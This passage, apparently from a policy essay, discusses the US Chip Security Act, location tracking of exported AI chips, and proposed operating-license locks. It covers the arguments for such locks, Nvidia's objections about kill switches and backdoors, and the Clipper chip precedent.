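| Remote disabling | Not required, but the study could lead to it | The law does not direct the Secretary to require it |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Expressly excluded |

Both versions are export measures, so neither would cover a shipment between two American sites. An agreement to gather chips at monitored sites would also have to cover domestic transfers.

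The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the defense bill. The Trump administration had discussed that bill's export measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

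Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the final defense bill. Eastland's sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the Act had changed very little, but the final text was not yet public and Congress still had to pass the bill. Eastland expected the Act to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act seemed likely to become law.

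### Tracking a chip does not lock it

A location check can show that a chip is missing or in the wrong country, but it does not stop the chip from working there. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), based on a report in MIT Technology Review, says the Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them.

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the House version, planned in 2025 to have regulators write rules both for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting without a proper export license, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In effect, a chip would have needed an export license to get an operating license. Tom's Hardware judged in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* that preventing a chip from starting would be significantly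 harder than finding it. In November 2026, Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to verify it. That bill would be much closer to the designs discussed here, though he had not yet said who would sign the licenses or how long they would last.

Nvidia has meanwhile accepted more tracking. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its previously voluntary Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 data center processors and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

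Nvidia did not say it would disable the chips of a customer who refused, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had disclosed no specific penalties. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to the customer, but this would not affect chips already delivered.

### The case for a lock

Smuggling gives supporters their most concrete argument. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, after brief stops in Southeast Asian ports. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that single shipments could be as large as 10,000 processors. Usually, a shell company imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels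 them, ships them to China and then disappears.

A government that learned of such a shipment from a location check would still have to recover 10,000 chips from a country that might not cooperate. With 30-day operating licenses, the chips would stop working within about a month, wherever they were, unless the smugglers had stockpiled licenses or could bypass the licensing. Buyers would presumably pay much less for chips that might stop working so soon. The same applies to chips stolen from a truck or warehouse, because the thief probably wouldn't have the owner's spare licenses or the means to alter thousands of chips.

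Locks would also make agreements between states easier to enforce. If a state left an agreement and expelled the inspectors, the other parties could stop renewing its licenses without having to attack or seize its data centers. The lock would have to be very strong, because the state could then work openly on a bypass. With a weaker lock, refusing to renew the licenses might gain the other parties only a few weeks or months.

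Buyers might also benefit. The Senate bill's introduction expresses the hope that chip security measures could lead to more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. If that happened, a company that is now refused chips might prefer locked ones to none.

### Nvidia's objections, and some replies

Nvidia made the best-known case against locks in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that built-in controls create a single point of failure. He listed equipment that depends on Nvidia's processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. An attacker who could disable those processors might do far more harm than a smuggler.

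Requiring several signatures and dividing chips into batches would make the issuer's key a less attractive target. Lawmakers could also limit locks to large AI data centers. Huizenga's amendment excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, and a lock with the same limit would not affect most of the processors in scanners and radar equipment. But hospitals also use software that runs in data centers, and a flaw in the license check could affect every chip, however many parties shared the key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection even to the location checks.

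Reber's argument is partly about secrecy. He objects to controls that can disable a processor without the user's knowledge and consent, and says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. An operating license need not be secret, because the chipmaker could publish the design and the buyer would know when each license ended. Nvidia already sells software that disables AI computing on virtual machines without a license. But those customers chose a product with that condition, whereas a lock required by law would come with the chip whether or not the buyer wanted it.

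Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. This objection is strong for foreign buyers, because a country with 100,000 American chips would have to consider, in every trade dispute, that Washington could let those chips stop working. If it bought chips elsewhere, the lock would cover fewer chips and American companies would lose sales. The House amendment addresses this risk for tracking by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

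China's reaction to the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, suggests that such distrust can arise even without a lock. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the regulator also demanded documentation. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The episode shows how the Chinese government might respond to a lock whose key Americans held, though it is not evidence that a backdoor existed.

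If China signed a treaty, it would have the same power over American chips as the United States had over Chinese ones, which might make the licensing system more acceptable to both. This would not reassure a smaller country that bought chips but had no share of the key. Majority rule with neutral members would give that country some protection, as would guaranteed notice before a license is refused. However, a long notice period would also give smugglers time to use the chips.

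Outages are probably the objection most customers would care about. A chip designer can reduce them with longer licenses, earlier renewals and a backup issuer, but honest customers would still lose the use of their chips when these measures failed. The objection is weaker for chips in transit or storage, where the worst result is usually a late start at the new site.

Some replies to the industry's objections apply only to location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's requirements were untested and possibly infeasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, answered that working prototypes of location checks already existed on Nvidia's H100. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could meet the requirements, though they never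 put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. Even if both replies are right, they do not show that a chipmaker could build a lock that the chip's owner could not bypass.

### The Clipper chip

Reber cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a way to decrypt them. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could decrypt calls alone. Each agency therefore had a veto, although both belonged to the same government.

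The Clipper chip did not win the public's trust. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access to their calls. Reber also argues that the system created central weaknesses an adversary could exploit, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

An operating license is less intrusive than Clipper because the issuer's key signs permissions and cannot decrypt anything the chip is working on. Someone who stole the key could run forbidden chips but could not read a customer's data. Otherwise the precedent fits quite well. Blaze's method let the device's owner bypass the system, which is the same threat a license check faces, and sharing the keys between two agencies did nothing to prevent it. Sharing the keys also did little to reassure people who trusted neither agency, so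 states that want others to accept a shared license key would probably have to include signers from outside their own governments and alliances.
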